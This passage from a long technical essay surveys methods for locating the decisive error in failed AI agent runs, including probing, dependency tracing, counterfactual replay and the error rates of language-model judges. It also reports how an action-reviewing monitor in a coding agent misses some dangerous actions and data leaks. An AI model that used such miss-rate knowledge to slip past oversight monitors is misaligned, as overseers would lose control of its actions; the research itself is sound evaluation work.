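Suppose that in the sales run, the reference model gives the newer file's name a probability of 40% and the trained model gives it 80%. With β set to 1, choosing that file scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the reference model gives the older file's name 60% and the trained model gives it 20%, choosing that file scores about −1.10. Combining these values over a step gives the step's score, and the step with the lowest score is the most likely error.

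This method requires no labels or extra training. On the long Who&When runs, it performed almost as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find decisive steps. Oh and colleagues also used it to choose among eight attempts at a task. Averaged over four benchmarks, the success rate rose from 33.1% for a typical attempt to 38.8% with one model, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with another. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they picked the best way of combining the values for each task, but using one fixed way for all tasks also beat the other methods they tried.

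The formula assumes that training reached the best possible result and that the true reference model is available. Developers often release only the final model, or the final model and an early version. In a puzzle game where the researchers had the true reference, the method found a successful attempt from every starting position. With an earlier public version as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

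Another, more basic limit is that the score measures what training encouraged. If training had taught the sales agent to take the first plausible file, loading the older file could score well.

### Whether judges know more than they answer

Zheng and colleagues suspected that models' internal states indicate which step failed, even though their answers to direct questions don't identify it. They ran Who&When logs through seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted values, on labelled runs to pick out the failing step.

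With Qwen 7B, the probe found the exact step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of asking the model. On long runs, the probe found it in 28.6%, compared with 7.1% for asking. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the model while it was answering. Some attention heads, parts of the model that pick out relevant text, often focused on the failing step, while others had more influence on the answer. They added a signal from the first group to the second, a method they call grafting. This raised Qwen 7B's score to 30.2% on short runs and 10.7% on long runs.

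However, the probe's score doesn't prove that the answer was already encoded in the model. The probe was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, while the prompted model was given none, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from that training. RecordRoute's results support this objection. It uses only words and fragments of words, with no language model, and after training on labelled runs it found the decisive step in 37.5% of the 126 short Who&When runs. The probes scored between 36.5% and 47.6% on the subset of short runs used to test them.

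Grafting is better evidence because it improves the model's own answer. However, the researchers used labelled runs to find the heads that focus on the failing step. They also didn't test grafting on the large commercial models, so it's unclear whether those have a similar gap.

### Planted errors

Another way to get labels with little effort is to plant errors. A researcher who changes one step of a good run knows exactly where the error is. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model continue each altered run as if nothing had happened. Some alterations made the task fail, others added useless steps, and others had the agent carry on when it should have stopped. The researchers paired 31,742 altered runs with their originals and used most of the pairs to train a 4-billion-parameter judge, also called TrajAD.

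In early tests, models named the right step up to about 71.5% of the time, but often couldn't identify what was wrong there. The planted errors were more often in the middle of a run, which may have made the step easier to guess. Liu and colleagues therefore also required the judge's description of the faulty step to loosely resemble the true description. By this measure, TrajAD scored 53.8%, while four models with up to 8 billion parameters that were not trained for this task all scored below 10%. The scoring for Who&When and Traverse has no such requirement, so some correct answers there may also be right for the wrong reason.

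TrajAD's ability to detect faulty runs transferred to a new kind of task better than its ability to locate the mistake. When tested on household-robot tasks, a version trained without them detected faulty runs almost as well as the version trained on everything (F1 of 83.1% versus 83.8%), but its localization score was 38.3% instead of 52.5%.

The difference between planted and natural errors is much larger in the results for RecordRoute. RecordRoute compares the steps of each failed training run in pairs and learns which words and fragments make a step more likely to be the error. Its main test was Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When. *ReCast* explains that the makers of this benchmark planted one error in each successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, which is rarely true of natural failures.

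RecordRoute found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 such runs. On TraceElephant, a set of 218 natural failures, it found the step in 27.1% of runs after training on runs from the same set. Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model with no special training, found it in 23.9%, or about seven fewer runs.

Natural errors may be harder to find, but planted errors also seem to leave traces. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in every step, RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the planted errors, so it must have relied heavily on something other than the steps' content. It also did much worse on agent systems it hadn't trained on, finding 49.0% of the planted errors, slightly fewer than the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have found.

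RecordRoute might still help decide which steps a person should read first, because it takes about a hundredth of a second per run on an ordinary processor. On the short Who&When runs, which contain natural failures, its top three suggestions included the decisive step 77.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for three random picks.

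## Tracing dependencies and replaying steps

An investigator can start from a doubtful result and work backwards, whereas a judge that reads a log from top to bottom has to consider every step, including many that had no effect on the answer. Working backwards requires a dependency graph, which has a point for each step and an arrow from each step to any later step that used its output. The investigator keeps only the steps that have a path of arrows to the result.

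Suppose the sales manager doubts the dip in August. The chart used monthly totals from steps 10 to 15, the totals used the orders cleaned in steps 4 to 9, and the orders came from the file loaded at step 3. If the agent had also looked up an exchange rate that it never used, the investigator could ignore that step. The dependency graph rules out little else, because almost everything in this run depends on the wrong file. It shows that the later steps only passed on the data loaded at step 3, but not that the file was the wrong one.

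### DeFA

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeFA, a system that relies mostly on language models to trace dependencies between steps. A model first works out the log's conventions, such as how a tool request is matched to its result, and ordinary code uses these conventions to link steps. The model then adds links that depend on meaning, for example where a calculation uses a number from an earlier web page. DeFA divides long runs into segments, and the model reads each segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

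Next, the model lists steps that may have broken a requirement of the task. For each one, it traces where the information came from and whether later steps used, worsened or corrected it. This produces a smaller graph of how the failure spread. A final judge picks the most likely decisive error from this graph by predicting what correcting the step would do, without rerunning the task.

In one run from the Who&When benchmark, agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved a ranking table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave five as the answer. DeFA linked these steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table listed *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the assistant had counted *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. The correct answer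 was six. Because step 12 had retrieved the right table and step 19 only repeated the count, DeFA attributed the error to step 16, as the human annotators had.

### FALAT

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should have gone, given the question, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer. The model doesn't see the agents' intermediate steps, because work that follows logically from an early error can make the error look reasonable.

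FALAT then summarizes the log by stage and by individual step. It looks for suspicious stages, then for suspicious steps within them, and checks those steps against the original log. A model labels the links between suspicious steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it or be unrelated to it, and it may also introduce a new error. FALAT discards steps whose effects were corrected or never reached the answer, keeps up to three candidates, and checks whether correcting each would have been enough to fix the answer.

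Once a model has chosen a plausible step, its later output may keep supporting that choice, so FALAT ends with a local check. The model generates arguments for and against the chosen step and each of the two steps on either side of it, and can then change its choice. This may separate an error from its immediate consequence, but it can't find a mistake made ten steps earlier. Rafi and colleagues measured the effect of removing other parts of FALAT but not this check, so its contribution is unclear.

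Both systems were tested on Who&When, though with different models. The table shows how often each found the exact step across all 184 runs. Rafi and colleagues report short and long runs separately, so their figures here are weighted averages.

| System | Language model | Exact step | Best specialized rival, same model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 43.5% | 9 |
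| DeFA | Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 42.4% | 8 |
| DeFA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.9% | 39.1% | 10 |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 39.7% | 30.9% | 9 |
| FALAT | GPT-5.4-Mini | 35.8% | 22.8% | 13 |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.2% | 23.8% | 11 |

DeFA's higher scores may come partly from newer models. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reached about 44% on the same runs with a judge that works in repeated rounds, so a system can outscore FALAT without using FALAT's typed links.

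The gains in the table also don't measure the value of tracing dependencies, because several of the other methods trace them too. Removing the links from DeFA is a better test. When Deng and colleagues gave the final judge the same candidate steps without the links between them, its accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, or 23 fewer runs judged correctly.

The links seem to help mainly with choosing between neighbouring steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeFA came within three steps of the right one in 69.0% of runs, while a judge that read the whole log did so in 72.8%. Many of these runs have only about nine steps, so getting within three is easy. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, where tracing should save the most reading, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

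### Missing links

If the graph lacks one arrow, the real source of an error may appear unconnected to the result. In DeFA's test with GLM-5.2, the labelled step never reached the final judge in about 17% of runs. FALAT summarizes the log in separate windows, and Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss links between distant steps.

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this when tracing a user's complaint back through a run. It scores each path from a step to the complaint. A step that looks relevant but has no path gets a low score of 0.12 instead of zero, so it stays in consideration.

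On 50 telecommunications runs, some with several marked causes, SIRCA found an average of 36.4% of the causes, while a judge reading the whole log found about 27%. However, only 19.6% of the steps SIRCA named were causes, compared with 23.2% for the judge. Jiang and colleagues think both differences arise because SIRCA keeps doubtful candidates.

### Unsupported claims in research agents

A research agent considers possible answers and abandons many of them, so its log is full of wrong guesses that do no harm. Suppose an agent has to find where a bridge's architect studied. It guesses the architect's name, searches for confirmation and finds none. None of this is a mistake, but if it then looks up that person's university as though the name were certain, it is relying on an unsupported claim.

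For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 research runs and divided them into spans, each a series of actions with one local purpose. Two language models proposed harmful spans, and human experts checked the proposals and could add their own. The experts found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs and in most of the failed ones. The researchers chose 1,000 runs with clear errors for a benchmark called TELBench, which averages about 12 spans per run.

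The auditing system DRIFT starts by listing the agent's claims. For each claim, it records where the agent introduced it and first relied on it, and which later spans used it. It then checks whether the evidence in the run supports the claim directly, weakly or not at all, or contradicts it. Finally, it marks the spans that relied on unsupported or contradicted claims, so a guess that the agent never relied on stays unmarked.

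The table shows how often DRIFT and a model reading the run directly found the first harmful span. The 400 hard runs have subtler errors or more distracting material.

| Model | All runs, direct reading | All runs, DRIFT | Hard runs, direct reading | Hard runs, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 24.1% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.3% | 23.7% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9% | 20.8% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
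| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.9% | 8.5% | 9.0% |

Picking one of 12 spans at random would be right about 8% of the time, so direct reading is only a little better than guessing. DRIFT is much better at finding harmful spans in general, with F1 scores between 48% and 55%. It often detects that a run has become unreliable without identifying where the problem began.

### Replaying a suspect step

All these systems infer what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this isn't enough, because someone who reads a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened in the same run. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) adds that editing a log can't show whether the agent would have recovered by itself.

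Counterfactual replay tests the correction directly. The investigator restores everything to its state just before the suspect step, substitutes a correct action and lets the agent continue. The investigator also replays the original action from the same point. The effect of the step is:

effect = P(success | step corrected) − P(success | step unchanged)

The second term is necessary because an agent may succeed on another attempt without any correction. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed, even with the model's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

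Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 reruns with a step corrected and 3 of 10 with it unchanged. The estimated effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and its standard error is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.20

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 0 to 0.8, so the correction may have done almost nothing or solved nearly the whole problem. This formula is only approximate with so few reruns. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives an 18% chance of a difference at least this large in either direction if the correction had no effect. With 100 reruns of each kind and the same success rates, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.27 to 0.53.

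Large effects take fewer reruns to detect. If the sales agent succeeded in 9 of 10 reruns with the right file and none of 10 with the wrong one, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But testing all 20 steps of that run with 10 reruns of each kind would take 400 partial runs. Dependency tracing could cut this to 60 by narrowing the search to, say, three candidate steps.

### What replay experiments have found

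*ReplayRCA* (2026) follows the formula closely. It restores the environment, replaces one action and lets the same agent finish the task five times. It also replays the original action five times, which it calls the placebo, and subtracts the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the replacement. With five reruns of each kind, the margin of error for one step can reach about 60 percentage points, so a single score is weak evidence.

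Luan and colleagues tested replay on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. Their program restarts a run, supplies the recorded model and tool responses up to a chosen step, then lets the agents continue live. This reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for rerunning live from the beginning. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the program reused two or three recorded events and 26 points when it reused nine or more.

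The researchers then intervened once at a step that showed symptoms such as repetition or an unresolved error, giving the agents advice based on those symptoms. This repaired 20.1% of the failures. Three complete reruns without advice repaired 6.9%, and one replay from a random step repaired 3.7%. The random replays didn't include advice about symptoms, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step.

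*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed a plan or an instruction at a suspect step and reran the remaining steps three times. The agents succeeded in 17.6% to 27.5% of reruns on web-research and general assistant tasks, and in 49.0% on mathematics problems. Two comparison methods that criticize the final answer repaired none of 26 failures. The paper reports no reruns without a change, so some of DoVer's successes may have been luck.

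A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is right. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, the correction told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but it could only scroll one page at a time. Between 29% and 67% of their tests on the web-research and assistant tasks were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and better handling of PDFs, DoVer could repair three of these cases.

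*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs. The researchers tried three replacements for each step and held the step responsible if any of them led to success. This rule makes false attributions likely when outcomes vary between attempts. If a run would succeed 20% of the time with the step unchanged, at least one of three attempts would succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The researchers executed the repaired steps only for programming tasks. For the other 354 repairs, a model predicted that the run would succeed.

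In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a suspect step by replaying it with a repair message, then use the outcome to revise which step they suspect. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and Wang's team also tried a placebo message and repairs at the wrong step. These controls help show whether the content and position of the repair matter, or any interruption would work as well.

### Rerunning the specimen or drawing a new one

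A replay has to start before the suspect step. If the sales run were restarted at step 4, every rerun would begin with the wrong file already loaded. Laboratories often check a doubtful result first by measuring the same specimen again, which has the same weakness because it repeats the analysis but not the collection.

Drawing a new specimen repeats the early step, but by then the patient may have changed, as the woman in Zoubi's report had after her transfusion. Replaying a saved agent run can avoid this problem if the investigator can restore the run's earlier state exactly.

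Saved states can leave out information needed to restore a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

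Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this fault. The final score was the same in every case, so the difference might not matter to someone who cares only about success rates.

Other changes are outside the investigator's control. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services among the limits on replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. If an agent has emailed a customer or paid a refund, the investigator cannot restore the earlier state and needs a simulated copy of the email or payment system to replay the step.

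Correcting only the text of the log can also mislead. If an investigator edits step 3 of the sales run to name the right file but leaves the wrong data in memory, the agent will continue from a situation that could not have occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting the run from a point before the error or correcting both the history and the environment.

They also cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents tried to fix several bugs in one codebase. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers restored a correct codebase each time, but only 36.5% when the agents continued from their own earlier work. Like Gurram's experiment, this shows that inherited errors can cause later failures.

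### When several corrections would work

In the sales run, replacing the action at step 3 with one that loads the right file would fix the result. So would stopping at step 10 to check the order dates, then reloading the data and cleaning it again. Replay would show a large effect for both steps, although the agent's only fault at step 10 was failing to discover its earlier mistake. A successful replay shows that changing a step was enough to fix the result, but not that the original step was a mistake.

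Replay may also show no effect for a real mistake. Suppose the agent loads the wrong year's file and later leaves out a region:

| Correction | Is the report right? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Load the right file | No |
| Include the missing region | No |
| Both | Yes |

Neither error is decisive by itself, because correcting one leaves the other in place. An investigator who corrects one step at a time would therefore find no effect for either. FALAT's definition allows for a smallest set of steps that must be corrected together, and SIRCA considers combinations of up to three imagined repairs.

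The first mistake and the decisive error can therefore lead to different fixes. To rescue one run, an engineer needs to find a step where a correction will lead to success. To prevent similar failures, the engineer also needs to know about earlier mistakes, including any that the agent happened to recover from. If an agent opens the wrong file and then corrects itself, correcting that step in a replay may not change the outcome, but another agent that makes the same mistake may not notice it.

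Ma and colleagues found that this ambiguity affects benchmarks too. They reviewed 29 runs from the Who&When benchmark and considered the human label uncertain in 14. Nine of these contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Some low scores on the benchmark may therefore come from asking for one responsible step when there were several.

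### Deciding whether a replay succeeded

Replay measures success rates, so it needs a way to recognize success. Even a benchmark's answer key or automatic test can pass a result that the agents had no sound basis for. In one task used by Luan and colleagues, agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they couldn't find the weather records. In one rerun, they answered 30%, based on general historical patterns. The benchmark accepted the answer, so the rerun counted as a repair although the agents still lacked the evidence.

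Without an answer key, the sales manager could judge a rerun by checking whether the order dates fell in the year she had asked for. But if she had thought of that check, she could have applied it to the original run and found the mistake without replaying anything.

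## False alarms, missed errors and when to stop a run

Comparing the order dates with the manager's request takes almost no effort, so a company could do it for every sales report. Most checks are less conclusive. If a laboratory or company runs one of these on every case and errors are rare, most alarms can be false even though the check is accurate.

Suppose a check has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it flags 90% of the errors and 1% of the sound cases. If a share p of all cases contain an error, its positive predictive value is:

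0.90 × p ÷ (0.90 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

For 10,000 cases, this gives:

| Share of cases with an error | Errors flagged | Sound cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

In every row, the check flags 90% of errors and 1% of sound cases. But when 0.5% of cases are errors, there are 199 sound cases for every error, so the check produces about twice as many false alarms as correct flags.

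### Predictive values in laboratories

Tests of specimen-swap models swap about half the specimens, which corresponds to the last row of the table, while hospital wards are closer to the top two rows. Lorde and colleagues report that the model built by Mitani and colleagues had a positive predictive value of 0.4353 (about 4 in 10 flags were correct), compared with 0.0037 (about 1 in 270) for ordinary delta checks. The two methods' areas under the ROC curve are much closer. Flagging samples at random would give a predictive value equal to the error rate, so these figures must assume fewer than 4 swaps per 1,000 samples.

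Sürmeli and colleagues calculated how their models would perform on a ward where 1 specimen in 200 is swapped. The model that used all nine blood count values had an F1 score of about 93% on test data in which half the specimens were swapped. On the ward, with the threshold set to catch 80% of swaps, only about 17% of its flags would be correct. A stricter threshold would raise that to about 34%, but the model would then catch only half the swaps. Sürmeli and colleagues doubt that this is good enough for routine use, because staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a similar model that Graham and colleagues tested mostly on children's blood counts. At a low error rate, its predictive value ranged from 0.01 to 0.75, depending on the threshold and the type of count.

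Most of the flags that Rosenbaum and Baron reviewed in their live trial had a clinical explanation. They argued that the model would still save work because it flags fewer samples than the laboratory's standard delta checks. That is a reasonable argument for replacing the delta checks with the model, although they reviewed only about a tenth of the flags.

### Predictive values of agent judges

The same arithmetic applies to the language models that Rahman and colleagues used as judges. Each judge's precision and recall on Traverse's 306 failed and 294 correct software runs give the number of correct runs it flagged. GPT-5.5 flagged about 161 of the correct runs, or 55%. The last two columns below apply each judge's rates to a company where 10% of runs fail.

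| Judge | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Flags that would be right | Unflagged runs that would be failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 14% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 74% | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 14% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 16% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62% | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 17% | 8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 raises far fewer alarms than GPT-5.5 but misses about two-thirds of the failures. If a company trusted every run Claude passed, 8% of the runs it accepted would still be failures, compared with 10% without a judge. The runs GPT-5.5 left unflagged would be less likely to be failures, but someone would have to review more than half of all runs. Newer models may be better at telling good runs from bad ones.

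Rahman and colleagues found that judges detect failures better in computer use (F1 up to 88.2%) than in software (up to 69.9%). Much of that difference arises because a larger share of the computer-use runs had failed. Of the 721 computer-use runs, 541 had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have an F1 of 85.7%. Flagging every software run would give an F1 of 67.5%, higher than five of the six judges scored.

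### Simulated errors and real ones

Detectors also tend to look better in tests because researchers often create the test errors themselves. The models that Maucione and colleagues trained on artificially diluted blood counts had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.99 on simulated contamination. On real counts labelled by experts, the area was 0.72 at Utah and 0.62 at Washington University. At the chosen threshold, the models caught 40% of the contaminated counts at Utah and 35% at Washington University. These percentages are rough because the samples appear to be small; the figures are consistent with 21 of 52 and 13 of 37.

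Part of the fall in precision comes from the base rate. Half the simulated counts were contaminated, compared with about 4% to 5% of the real ones, and precision drops as errors become rarer. At Utah's threshold, 81% of the flags were correct, but 99% would have been if half the real counts had been contaminated. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, and it fell much less, from 0.99 to 0.972 at Utah and from 0.98 to 0.957 at Washington University. This smaller drop suggests that real contamination is somewhat harder to recognize than simulated contamination, or that the experts mislabelled some counts.

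Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad give a similar warning about a robot that sorts blood tubes. Şişman and colleagues ran 1,000 tubes through it five times, using seven prepared scenarios, and it was 99.98% accurate. These tests don't show how it would handle faults its designers hadn't prepared for.

### Inserted errors in agent benchmarks

RecordRoute scored much lower on natural errors than on planted ones, which suggests that agent benchmarks have the same problem. To find the cause, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave a simple word-based classifier one step at a time from Who&When Pro, so it couldn't compare a step with anything earlier in the run. It still picked out the planted error in all 311 runs from one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another.

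In the smaller group, the method of planting errors had left an even simpler clue. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right in 310 of the 311 runs. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without such training, scored 58.8%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points because they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. The scores of the two untrained judges they tested fell by at most 9 points.

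Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both kinds of failure, so Xu and Gao could compare them directly. Each method had to name the first faulty turn:

| Method | 108 inserted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading one turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier using a model's hidden states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
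| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The hidden-state classifier ranks first overall only because about two-thirds of the failures are inserted. DeepSeek would lead if inserted errors made up less than 63% of failures. But the type of task may explain some of the gap, because every coding failure in the test was inserted. Among the 68 failures on tool-using tasks, the word classifier's advantage on inserted errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, which could be chance.

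Inserted errors aren't always easier to diagnose than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared inserted faults in data pipelines with ten real incidents. GPT-5 named the right root cause for 43% of the inserted faults and 70% of the real ones, and GPT-5-mini did so for 19% and 45%. Almost all the real faults were logic mistakes that caused no error message, while the inserted ones included many other kinds. Ten incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and incidents that researchers can reproduce and fix may be easier to diagnose than most.

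Researchers still insert errors into runs because they lack enough natural ones. According to *CatchBench* (2026), there is no large collection of labelled real failures of the kinds it studies, such as an agent working from outdated information. One of its safeguards is to test whether a program that looks only for traces of the insertion can tell altered runs from clean ones. If it can, a detector could score well on the benchmark without recognising the errors themselves.

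### When the reference labels are wrong

A detector can also look worse than it is if the people who labelled the test cases missed errors that it caught. Lorde and colleagues describe a neural network that Demirci and colleagues trained to decide which chemistry results a laboratory could release without human review. They compared its decisions on 3,829 samples with those that specialists made during normal work. By that standard, the network caught only 27.8% of the invalid results.

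Specialists then re-examined the disagreements without time pressure. They found that 127 results they had accepted and the network had rejected were invalid, and that nine they had rejected were valid. With the labels corrected, the network's sensitivity was 91%. The percentages imply that the specialists had originally rejected only a few dozen results, so the 127 additions greatly changed the measured sensitivity.

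The corrected figure is probably too high, though. The specialists rechecked only the cases where they and the network disagreed, so invalid results that both had accepted were still counted as valid. If there were 50 such results, the true sensitivity would be below 70%.

Undetected errors affect the specimen-swap models too. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.17 unnoticed mix-ups per 1,000 samples, almost three times the rate that staff detect. Their data probably include some of these mix-ups labelled as sound samples, so when a model correctly flags one, it counts as a false alarm.

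Agent benchmarks can mislabel a good run as a failure because of a broken test or a missing program. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends ruling out such faults first by rerunning the same work with one thing changed, such as the test environment, to see whether the failure persists. It also warns that pooling several automated judges doesn't by itself make their verdict reliable.

### Interruptions that do harm

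Even a correct alarm helps only if the response to it improves the run. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. The model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On HotpotQA questions, these interventions cut the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%, and that of GLM-4.7 by between 0 and 4 percentage points.

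Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing tasks that succeed with the intervention, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful tasks that it spoils. If a share p of tasks fail without it, the success rate changes by:

p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention therefore helps only if the failure rate p is greater than d ÷ (r + d). In a 50-task trial on simulated household chores, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even point was 82%. The agent was failing 89% of the time, so the formula predicts that intervening would help. On the full set of 202 tasks, the warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. Both r and d also include ordinary variation between attempts.

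Changing the alarm threshold didn't make the method improve accuracy on HotpotQA. One agent answered 57% of the questions correctly without interruptions, and between 43% and 54% at the six thresholds tested. A perfect predictor, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have added 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents. Letting the agent finish two attempts and always picking the better one would have added 7 to 11.

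Nearly all the harm on HotpotQA came from interruptions at the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening that early. This is a problem for anyone trying to catch early errors, but the advice may not apply to long runs, because these agents were limited to 15 actions. The alarm also gave no evidence of a particular mistake. When the researchers replaced the standard warning with a specific explanation written by the agent's own model, one agent did a little better and MiniMax-M2.1 did much worse. They didn't test corrections based on outside evidence, such as a file's dates.

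### Choosing an action

The response to an alarm should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of letting an error through, and c the cost of the action itself, including any delay. The action fixes a share r of the errors and spoils a share d of the sound runs. If p is now the probability that this particular run contains an error, the expected cost is:

c + p × (1 − r) × M + (1 − p) × d × M

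When c is zero, comparing this with the loss from continuing, p × M, gives the same break-even point as Vasudev and colleagues' rule. The loss from a false alarm is the loss from taking the action when nothing was wrong.

Suppose 2% of sales runs contain a serious early error, and a judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound runs. A flag then raises the chance of an error from 2% to 27%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.2%. The company has four options, with invented costs:

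- It can continue, which costs nothing and fixes nothing.
- It can recheck the dates and totals against other records for £2, which fixes 80% of errors.
- It can roll back and start again for £20. This fixes only half the errors, because the agent may choose the same file, and spoils 2% of sound runs.
- It can ask the manager, which costs £60 in time and delay and fixes 95% of errors.

If the next step is drawing a chart, an error costs £20, the price of redoing the work once someone notices. If the next step is ordering stock that the company can't return, an error costs £10,000. The expected costs are:

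| Action | Chart next, no flag | Chart next, flag | Order next, no flag | Order next, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | £0.04 | £5.40 | £21 | £2,690 |
| Recheck | £2.00 | £3.10 | £6 | £540 |
| Roll back | £20 | £23 | £230 | £1,510 |
| Ask the manager | £60 | £60 | £61 | £190 |

Before the chart, the company should recheck only the runs the judge flags and let the others continue. Before the order, it should recheck every run and ask the manager about the flagged ones. The same flag leads to different actions because an error costs 500 times as much at the later point. Rolling back is never the cheapest option here, but it makes sense once a recheck has shown what was wrong, because the agent can then restart with the right file.

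With the same costs, asking the manager before the order is better than rechecking once the chance of an error passes about 4%. Before the chart, even a recheck isn't worthwhile until the chance reaches 12.5%. A judge's score can be used as this probability only if someone has calibrated it against real outcomes. Vasudev and colleagues found that their model's raw scores were often overconfident, and that a correction fitted on question-answering made the model intervene too rarely on household tasks.

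The harm from a missed error also depends on whether the error makes the run fail. *VERSE* (2026) inserted single faults into 297 successful runs, producing 3,868 altered runs, of which 35.7% failed. Runs with faults in tool calls, logic or edits failed in 44% to 50% of cases, but those with faults in the agent's context failed in only 6.7%. With two faults together, 81% of runs failed. A company could use such rates to estimate M, though some runs would probably have failed when replayed even without the inserted fault.

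### Checks before irreversible steps

The best place for a slow or compute-intensive check is just before an irreversible step. By then the run has produced most of its evidence, and acting on that evidence can still prevent the loss. Checks that take little time or compute are worth running earlier as well. Comparing the dates at step 3 of the sales run would save the work of the next 17 steps.

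Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system of this kind in the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and version control can reverse the edits. A language model reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. The review has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders the actions the first flagged.

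| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

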